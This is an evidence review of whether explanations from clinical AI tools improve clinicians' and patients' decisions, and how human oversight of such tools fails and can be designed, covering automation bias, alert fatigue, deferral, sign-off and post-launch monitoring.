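In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop exchanging enough oxygen or carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. In two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers deliberately biased. The explanations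 were heat maps of the X-rays.

| Model | Change from baseline, prediction only | Change from baseline, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, clinicians who saw explanations did about 1.5 percentage points better than those who didn't, although the two groups' margins of error overlapped widely. With the biased model, they did 2.3 points better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether explanations gave clinicians any protection against biased advice. It is good evidence that they did not protect clinicians fully, since even 7.2 points is well short of the 11.3 points by which biased advice reduced their performance.

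The explanations did contain clues that something was wrong. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the image had a reason to distrust the prediction. Jabbour concluded that developers need to find ways to explain models to clinicians understandably.

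### A trial in which heat maps helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported a more encouraging result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. They asked 113 US radiologists to check 50 chest X-rays each for visible lung lesions. Every radiologist saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where lower scores meant a lesion was more likely. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

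| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 4.7 percentage points higher among radiologists with heat maps. Since both groups detected the same share of lesions, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Only 7 of the 50 X-rays showed a lesion. The published figures imply that radiologists without heat maps wrongly reported lesions on about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays, and those with heat maps on about 10. The AI alone would have raised three false alarms, though it also missed two of the seven lesions. Radiologists without heat maps reported lesions more readily than the AI did, and the heat maps brought radiologists closer to it. Those with heat maps took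 no longer over each image, at a little over ten seconds.

The heat maps seem to have made radiologists trust the AI more rather than judge its advice better. Radiologists with heat maps followed more of the correct advice but also rejected less of the wrong advice. The fall in rejections might be due to chance, because the AI was wrong about only five X-rays, but the results don't support the claim that heat maps helped radiologists catch its mistakes.

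Hatherley and colleagues make that claim in their defence of post hoc explanations, quoting Senoner and colleagues' general conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions. That conclusion holds only for a separate experiment in the Senoner paper, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Heat maps raised the share of correct advice the workers followed from 93.5% to 98.6%, and the share of wrong advice they rejected from 86.4% to 96.9%.

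The factory workers improved on both measures, perhaps because they could easily check the heat map. They had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, so they could check the highlighted spot against it to see whether a part was missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow, by contrast, still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

### Why the two trials differ

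Heat maps suited some of the tasks better than others. A heat map can direct a radiologist to a lung lesion. Diagnosing the cause of respiratory failure also depends on the patient's history and blood tests, which a heat map of the X-ray doesn't show.

The trials also differed in their participants. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists had worked in the specialty for 13.5 years on average. Jabbour and colleagues recruited clinicians who provide general hospital care, with a median age of 34. These clinicians may have been less able than the radiologists to tell whether a highlighted area made sense, but neither trial tested this by giving the same heat maps to both kinds of clinician.

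Poor heat maps are a less convincing explanation for Jabbour and colleagues' result, because the maps pointed to some of the irrelevant features that the biased model used. Senoner and colleagues found that two other methods gave maps similar to theirs. Neither trial varied the quality of the maps, so neither can show how much quality matters.

The trials differed most in the AI's errors. Senoner and colleagues' AI was wrong about 5 of 50 X-rays, while half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' trial came from a model built to be systematically wrong. Greater trust in the AI can't fully explain the trials' results. If explanations simply made people more trusting, they would help in the first trial and do harm in the second, but Jabbour and colleagues' explanations didn't increase the damage from the biased model.

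Senoner and colleagues suggest that the benefit in Jabbour and colleagues' trial may also have been smaller because seeing biased explanations made the clinicians trust the AI less. This could explain why explanations of the standard model helped only a little. It fits the biased cases less well, because clinicians who trusted the AI less should have found it easier to reject bad advice.

### The wider evidence

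A newer trial found a modest average benefit from explanations, but many participants did not improve. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI advice alone and, in another phase, with AI advice and explanations. Their average balanced accuracy was 79.9% with advice alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Practice may have contributed to the difference because the same people worked under both conditions.

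Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when they saw the explanation for a wrong answer, and the argument that explanations improve safety depends on this effect. Only 2 of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, so it's uncertain how far these results apply to a busy ward.

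*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, similarly found that they sometimes helped but quite commonly had no effect or made people perform worse.

The largest pooled estimate comes from a meta-analysis of experiments in medicine and many other fields, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). Across 7,706 participants, people who received AI advice with an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received advice without one (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). The balanced accuracy of the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study seems to have had a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points, so an effect of this size would raise it by about one percentage point.

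Even this effect may be overstated. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from faults such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Haag also compared explained advice with no help and found a much larger effect, 0.52. The two estimates come from partly different experiments, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But they suggest that most of the benefit of an explained AI tool comes from its advice rather than its explanations.

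### Written explanations for people without medical training

Patients increasingly read their own test results online, where an AI tool could help them understand the wording. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, tested a simple written explanation on 4,302 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read a sentence from a radiology report, along with the sentences around it, and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. One group had no AI help, another saw an AI suggestion, and the third saw the suggestion and a sentence naming the words it was based on. For a report that called the ear canal clear and the eardrum normal, the explanation named "normal" and "clear".

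Three people judged each sentence under each condition, and the researchers took the majority answer. The odds that this answer was right were about 1.5 times as high with an explained suggestion as with an unexplained one. They were 2.3 times as high for sentences that people without AI had misjudged and 1.4 times as high for the others, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Genc and colleagues conclude that explanations mainly help people who start with the wrong idea. That is plausible, but the difference between 2.3 and 1.4 could be due to chance.

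Their conclusion that explanations helped more when the AI was confident is also doubtful, because their regression table shows a clear effect for low-confidence suggestions and almost none for high-confidence ones.

The experiment's results are encouraging for short explanations that refer to words the reader can see. They are weaker evidence about patients' understanding, because the participants weren't reading about their own bodies, and because a patient can correctly label a sentence "abnormal" without knowing whether the finding is dangerous.

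### What clinicians and patients prefer

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German professionals who treat heart patients (12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist) what they thought of three kinds of explanation. They saw a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to predict whether a patient with heart failure is about to deteriorate. All the participants saw the prediction for the same patient, explained with a SHAP chart, a set of counterfactuals and an "anchor", a rule stating which conditions lead to the prediction.

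Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the anchor last. Participants liked the chart's bars and colours because they could take them in quickly, although one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Several wanted more clinical context, such as normal ranges and changes over time. One said that an 83% risk meant little alone, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately. Some liked counterfactuals as a guide to treatment, but some misread the separate scenarios as steps to take in order. Many thought they learned nothing new from the anchor.

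Some reasons for liking SHAP are worrying. Ten participants said the chart matched their clinical judgement. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and the chart showed that it did. Such a match may reassure a doctor even when the prediction is wrong. Nine participants also responded favourably when asked what they could learn from the chart about the prediction's accuracy, which SHAP points can't show.

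Haas and colleagues didn't measure decisions, so their interviews can't show whether the favourite explanation was also the most useful. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both preference and accuracy in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with a chatbot that presented its reasons as highlighted text, a table, a decision tree or a flowchart. The doctors trusted and preferred the highlighted text most, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. This is only modest evidence that preference doesn't match benefit, because average accuracy was above 95% even when the chatbot was less reliable, which left little room for any format to improve it. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation.

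Explanations seem to increase trust more consistently than they improve decisions. In the review of medical imaging studies, explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, while only 5 of the 13 comparisons in Jackson and colleagues' review found better performance. The two reviews covered different studies, but their results are a good reason not to treat a satisfaction survey as proof that an explanation improves decisions.

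Patients differ in how much they want to know about how an AI tool reaches its results. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), patients, caregivers and clinicians wanted to see what information had produced a result. One clinician asked, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" Participants in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (2025) cared less about how AI worked. They relied on health professionals to judge the tool and explain the diagnosis, much as they did with MRI scans.

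Patients' preferences may also have little effect on what they do. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), patients favoured simple risk calculators whose results are easy to explain, and had less trust in clinicians who used AI for predictions. Yet the use of AI didn't change how likely they said they were to follow the advice.

*Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025) found in an experiment that explaining the diagnosis improved people's ratings of a consultation, whether it was with a doctor, an AI system, or both. This is a reason to explain diagnoses to patients, but higher ratings don't show that people understood the diagnosis or made better decisions.

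### When explanations have helped

Explanations have helped most clearly when people could check them against something in front of them, such as a circuit board or the words of a report. People don't always need professional expertise to do this. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the Siemens workers. In an earlier experiment, Gaube and colleagues marked the relevant areas of X-rays by hand. The marks helped doctors in internal and emergency medicine but made no significant difference to radiologists, who may already have known where to look.

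But expertise can matter when the AI's advice is uncertain. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not other clinicians. They also found some evidence that explaining the result for the individual patient works better than describing the model in general.

Explanations have also helped when the advice was mostly right but clinicians rejected too much of it, as the radiologists did. A hospital can't count on this benefit until it knows how accurate the tool is on its own patients, because an explanation that makes staff trust an inaccurate tool more will do harm.

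Doctors might also use explanations better if they found out afterwards whether the advice had been right. Without such feedback, they have little chance to learn which explanations tend to accompany false alarms. There is little research on this, however. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten told participants whether their answers had been correct, and none tested what difference that made.

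## Human oversight: how it fails and how it can be designed

Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a clinician, whether or not the tool explains its advice. The clinician is meant to catch the tool's errors but may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a clinician keeps 95% of its correct advice and corrects 30% of its wrong advice. The final decision would then be right in an average of 88.5 cases out of 100, fewer than if the clinician had always followed the tool.

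| | Right answers where the tool was right (90 cases) | Right answers where the tool was wrong (10 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Tool and clinician | 85.5 | 3 | 88.5 |

The pair does worse than the tool alone, even though the clinician rarely rejects good advice. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that clinicians correct and *f* the share of its correct answers that they overturn, the condition from the safety argument for overriding to reduce errors can be written as

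*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

The right-hand side is the odds that the tool is right, here 9 to 1. To raise accuracy, a clinician must therefore be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a correct one. This clinician is only six times as likely (30% against 5%). If the tool were right 70% of the time, the ratio would only have to exceed 2.3, and the same clinician would raise accuracy from 70% to 75.5%.

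A hospital can check whether this condition holds by reviewing only the cases in which clinicians overrode the tool. In every 100 cases in the example, overrides fix 3 errors and create 4.5, so they add 1.5 errors overall. Reviewers can give more weight to the worse kind of error, such as a missed cancer.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's advice without checking it, lowers the share of errors that clinicians correct. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues measured its effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors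 in the advice on three of the six cases.

Doctors who were offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the harm in those cases was presumably greater than this average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the model.

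The trial shows that the course didn't fully protect doctors from flawed AI advice, but Sánchez points out that it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison and found that wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

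Experience gives some protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
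|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem in practice, because the error rate was far higher than in real screening and no patient's health depended on the ratings. Advice from people can also mislead. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

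A tool can also mislead by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But its result is a reason for caution about tools that mark only suspicious areas, because readers may treat an unmarked area as safe.

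Clinicians may keep trusting a tool even when they have evidence against it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two experiments in which an AI system misclassified patients. In the first, a treatment worked moderately well in both groups of patients the physicians saw, and in the second it worked in neither. The physicians had the information to override the classification but didn't use it, and in the second experiment they didn't notice that the treatment was useless. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), AI helped medical students most where they were weakest, but the students didn't seem able to tell when it had helped their diagnosis and when it had harmed it.

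Evidence from real care is less alarming. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They apparently caught the other errors, perhaps because many doctors can read an electrocardiogram themselves in a minute or two. That would fit a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to a tool more when its output is harder to check.

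*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs of doctors copying a language model. Notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot were statistically indistinguishable from other doctors' notes, from diagnosis to treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that they checked its output carefully.

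### Dismissing alerts that are right

Alert fatigue is the opposite failure, in which staff see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop paying attention to them. The hypothetical sepsis tool described earlier produced 135 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 95 were false. If each alert takes two minutes to check, staff spend four and a half hours on them, including more than three on false ones. If staff start dismissing half of all alerts unread, they would act on only 20 of the 50 patients with sepsis, and the tool's effective sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40%.

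Most research on dismissed alerts concerns older software that uses fixed rules to warn of drug allergies, interactions and unsafe doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians treating outpatients overrode about 53% of such alerts. Reviewers judged only about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate, so both the software and the clinicians were often wrong.

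A hospital can learn little about how well oversight is working from the override rate alone. Sánchez notes that a rate near zero could mean that staff accept everything uncritically, that the model is accurate, that the cases are easy or that the software leaves no opportunity to disagree. A high rate could reflect careful doctors, tired doctors or a bad tool. The hospital has to examine individual overrides to find out which.

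The same doctor may accept a wrong suggested diagnosis and dismiss a correct alert. These failures have opposite effects on the override rate, but both can come from a lack of time, because accepting a diagnosis and closing an alert are usually the quickest ways to continue working. Telling doctors to be more sceptical might therefore reduce automation bias but worsen alert fatigue.

Hospitals can reduce alerts by raising the threshold, but they then miss more patients. They could also send some alerts to a nurse who reviews them for several wards. This would interrupt other staff less often, but the hospital would have to pay for that nurse's time.

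### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor who stops practising a task may become worse at checking a machine that does it. Sánchez found direct evidence of this loss of skill in only one study, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) during colonoscopy. The researchers looked at colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

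Before AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study didn't randomise anyone, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The patients may have differed, and Sánchez adds that seasonal changes or other trends could have played a part. Some critics noted that the centres performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those done with AI, so the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired. Three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts. The finding justifies larger studies, but it doesn't yet show that AI makes doctors less skilled.

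Even a real loss of this size wouldn't by itself be a reason to avoid the technology. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients would benefit while the software was running, and the loss would matter when it failed or the hospital switched it off. It could also matter if endoscopists became less able to notice growths the software missed.

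### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in many fields, is the largest attempt to measure how well people and AI work together. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, but about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

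Human-AI pairs tended to perform worse when making decisions and better when creating content. They also outperformed both partners when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The balance between overrides that correct errors and overrides that introduce them may explain this. People who are better at the task can often recognise the AI's errors, whereas a more accurate AI leaves them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake.

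A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. As described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also took slightly less time per case (519 seconds against 565), but that could be chance too. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but Sánchez notes that the trial didn't test these explanations.

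How bad Vaccaro and colleagues' result looks depends on what the team is compared with. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together in healthcare and found that most reported benefits. The two reviews needn't conflict, since a team can beat unaided doctors and still do worse than the AI alone. The comparison with unaided doctors matters to a hospital that would otherwise have no AI, while the comparison with AI alone matters to one deciding whether a doctor should check every output. Vaccaro and colleagues covered only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so we can infer little about current language models from their estimate. Better models could widen the gap between the team and the AI alone, because doctors would have fewer errors to catch.

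Doctors' knowledge can improve on AI even when their overrides don't, if the system collects their judgement in the right way. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or models alone, because the two made different errors. The doctors and models made their diagnoses separately and a formula combined them, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept a model's advice.

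### Judging before seeing the advice

Having clinicians record a diagnosis before the software shows its own is one way to preserve their independent judgement. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which uses a small obstacle to make people think before they accept an answer. Other forms make people wait for the advice or ask for it.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested all three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People who faced an obstacle followed wrong suggestions less often than those who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed many. People also liked the designs with obstacles less. The obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, and a hospital can't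 assume that a tired doctor will behave like them.

A test with clinicians was less encouraging. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them defend it. In the override arithmetic, judging first can raise both *c* and *f*, and with an accurate tool even a small rise in *f* can cancel the benefit.

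Fogliato and colleagues found that judging first didn't lengthen the task. A forced wait does, since a 30-second delay on each of 100 scans adds 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Judging first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, a benefit that neither experiment measured. The hospital can later use this record to work out how often the tool changed a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

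### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

A tool could also help clinicians decide which outputs to check by stating its confidence in each one. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and clinicians can spend more time checking answers with lower confidence.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a version of this on 72 physicians with AI training. As in their earlier trial, the physicians worked on six cases and could consult a language model, whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average of ratings by three different language models. These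 physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the better results for any safeguard, but the test probably favoured it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used errors that the researchers had inserted, and there was no reason to expect other language models to make the same ones. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes on their own, and all three could then approve a wrong answer. The physicians also saw both kinds of information at once, so the trial can't show which helped. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that displayed the AI's confidence and those that didn't.

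Doctors can read a coloured light in a second, but checking the answers marked red or amber takes longer. If 20 of 100 answers are red or amber and each takes three minutes to check, that adds an hour. The hospital saves time overall only if doctors can safely spend less time on the green answers, and a green light may encourage automation bias.

A tool can instead abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is low. In 2022, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues compared ways of doing this, using wildlife photographs rather than medical images. People were most accurate when they were told that the AI had passed the picture to them but were not shown its uncertain guess. This suggests that showing a doubtful answer with a warning may be worse than leaving it out. But when a tool abstains, the clinician has to do the whole task unaided, and these cases are likely to be the hardest and take the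 longest.

### Software that decides who decides

A tool that abstains considers only its own confidence, but the clinician may be no better at the cases it finds difficult. In "learning to defer", developers train a model to predict which of the two is more likely to be right in each case. It needs past cases with the tool's output, the clinician's judgement and the correct answer. The rule is roughly to send a case to the clinician if

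P(clinician right | case) − cost of the clinician's time > P(tool right | case).

Suppose a tool and a clinician have these success rates on 80 clear scans and 20 blurred ones.

| | Clear scans (80) | Blurred scans (20) | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 97% | 62% | 90.0 |
| Clinician | 85% | 80% | 84.0 |
| Tool reads clear scans, clinician reads blurred ones | 97% | 80% | 93.6 |

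The combination is more accurate than either alone, even though the clinician is less accurate than the tool overall, because nobody overturns the tool's answers on clear scans. If the clinician were right on only 60% of blurred scans, deferring to the clinician on those scans would lower accuracy.

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google tested a deferral system called CoDoC in 2023, using stored mammograms and the decisions British radiologists had made about them. Compared with the usual British practice of two readers and an arbitrator, the system would have reduced false positives by 25% and radiologists' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. These figures assume that radiologists would perform as they had in the past. But a radiologist who received only difficult cases might tire sooner or lose the sense of what an ordinary scan looks like.

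The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence for a simpler way of dividing the work. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Sánchez's summary of the results for more than 105,000 women, radiologists in the AI-supported group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), which suggests that reading less didn't cause radiologists to miss additional dangerous cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

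In MASAI a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the software controlled only how much human attention each woman got. With full deferral, clinicians never see the cases the tool handles alone, so they can't catch errors it makes with high confidence. A hospital has to look for those errors by checking a sample of these cases afterwards.

### Signing off an AI consultation

Language models can now question a patient, suggest a diagnosis and draft a treatment plan, leaving the doctor to approve the result. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a Google system.

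g-AMIE interviews the patient by text without giving a diagnosis or advice. A separate program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. When g-AMIE has enough information, it writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, a likely diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor then reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient. The patient therefore gets no diagnosis until a doctor approves it, but the doctor doesn't have to be present for the interview.

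The researchers chose the medical conditions, and a laboratory that prepares clinical examinations turned them into 60 scenarios for actors. Each actor had the same consultation with g-AMIE, with a doctor early in their career, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three interviewers worked under the same restrictions. The reviewers were 20 doctors with more experience, who did not know who had conducted each interview. Independent doctors then judged the notes before and after editing.

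The reviewing doctors approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. But their edits improved its diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. Editing improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios when an early-career doctor had written the note, and in ten when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had. The override arithmetic predicts this, since g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with and left reviewers less to correct.

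The sign-off improved safety less than a 93% approval rate might suggest. The independent doctors judged that in most cases the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately. The system asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms it should have covered, and a reviewer reading a transcript may not notice a missing question. In about one interview in ten, the system also gave individual advice before any doctor could intervene. The study didn't plant dangerous errors in the notes, so it can't show how often reviewers would have caught them.

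Reviewing took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study of AMIE. The saving is plausible, but it comes from comparing separate studies. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't reproduce current practice and probably understates how well clinicians perform, since they rarely interview patients by text while barred from advising them.

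Sign-off still has benefits that a comparison of diagnoses doesn't measure. A doctor can recognise that a patient needs to be seen in person, and the patient knows who is responsible. But edits harmed g-AMIE's diagnosis more often than they improved it, so a better design might let the doctor approve the diagnosis, ask the system a question or call the patient. It might also require the doctor to state a reason for any change. The study didn't test this design.

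### Watching the tool after launch

An AI tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes its software. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists changes in patients, devices, diagnostic codes and clinical practice among the causes. A clinician who sees one alert at a time can't easily notice the decline, so hospitals need to monitor outputs in bulk.

Monitoring depends on logs. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the software version, the relevant inputs and output, and the clinician's interpretation whenever the output materially affects care. If false alarms rise in April, the log can show whether the vendor updated the model in March or a laboratory started reporting lactate in a different unit. Software can record most of this automatically, but a doctor needs perhaps half a minute to write down a reason for accepting or rejecting advice,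 so hospitals might ask for one only in important cases.

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 randomly chosen sepsis alerts each month and normally finds that about 30 are correct. The count would fall to 20 or fewer by chance in only about one month in 60, so a count that low is a good reason to investigate. If the share of correct alerts fell to 15%, a single monthly review would detect the drop more than nine times out of ten. At five minutes per alert, the review takes a little over eight hours a month.

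Patients the tool missed are harder to find. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 865 patients without an alert had sepsis, so a random sample of 100 would include about one of them. The hospital would do better to start with patients who were eventually diagnosed with sepsis and check whether the tool had flagged them. Successful treatment can also make an alert look false in the record, because antibiotics given in response to the alert may stop an infection from becoming sepsis.

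There is little evidence about which monitoring methods work best. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 relevant sources. Most offered opinions or simulations, and only one was an official guideline. Some hospitals have started to write their own rules from experience. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that an English hospital developed from problems with a fracture detection tool and a tool that supports prostate scans. The researchers have so far applied the checklist only to the projects it came from, which is a weak test.

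Many deployments may have no formal monitoring by clinicians. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a short article by Yesil (2026), describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so its methods are difficult to check, and the hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* describes an exception, a trial at several hospitals called RAPIDx AI, which collected feedback from doctors and nurses during deployment and adapted the tool to each site.

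The gap may exist partly because, as Agyei (2026) argues in *Beyond the algorithm*, hospitals and vendors don't always make clear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting a clinical tool. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario interpretation of medical images* (2025) tells clinicians to know how to identify false positives and false negatives and what to do about them. This is sensible, but a radiologist can't estimate an error rate from a few memorable mistakes. Someone has to collect the cases, and the hospital has to give that person enough time to do it.

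Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had caused many spurious alerts. It already had a committee with the authority to do this. A hospital without such a committee might have left doctors to dismiss the alerts individually, which is how alert fatigue starts.

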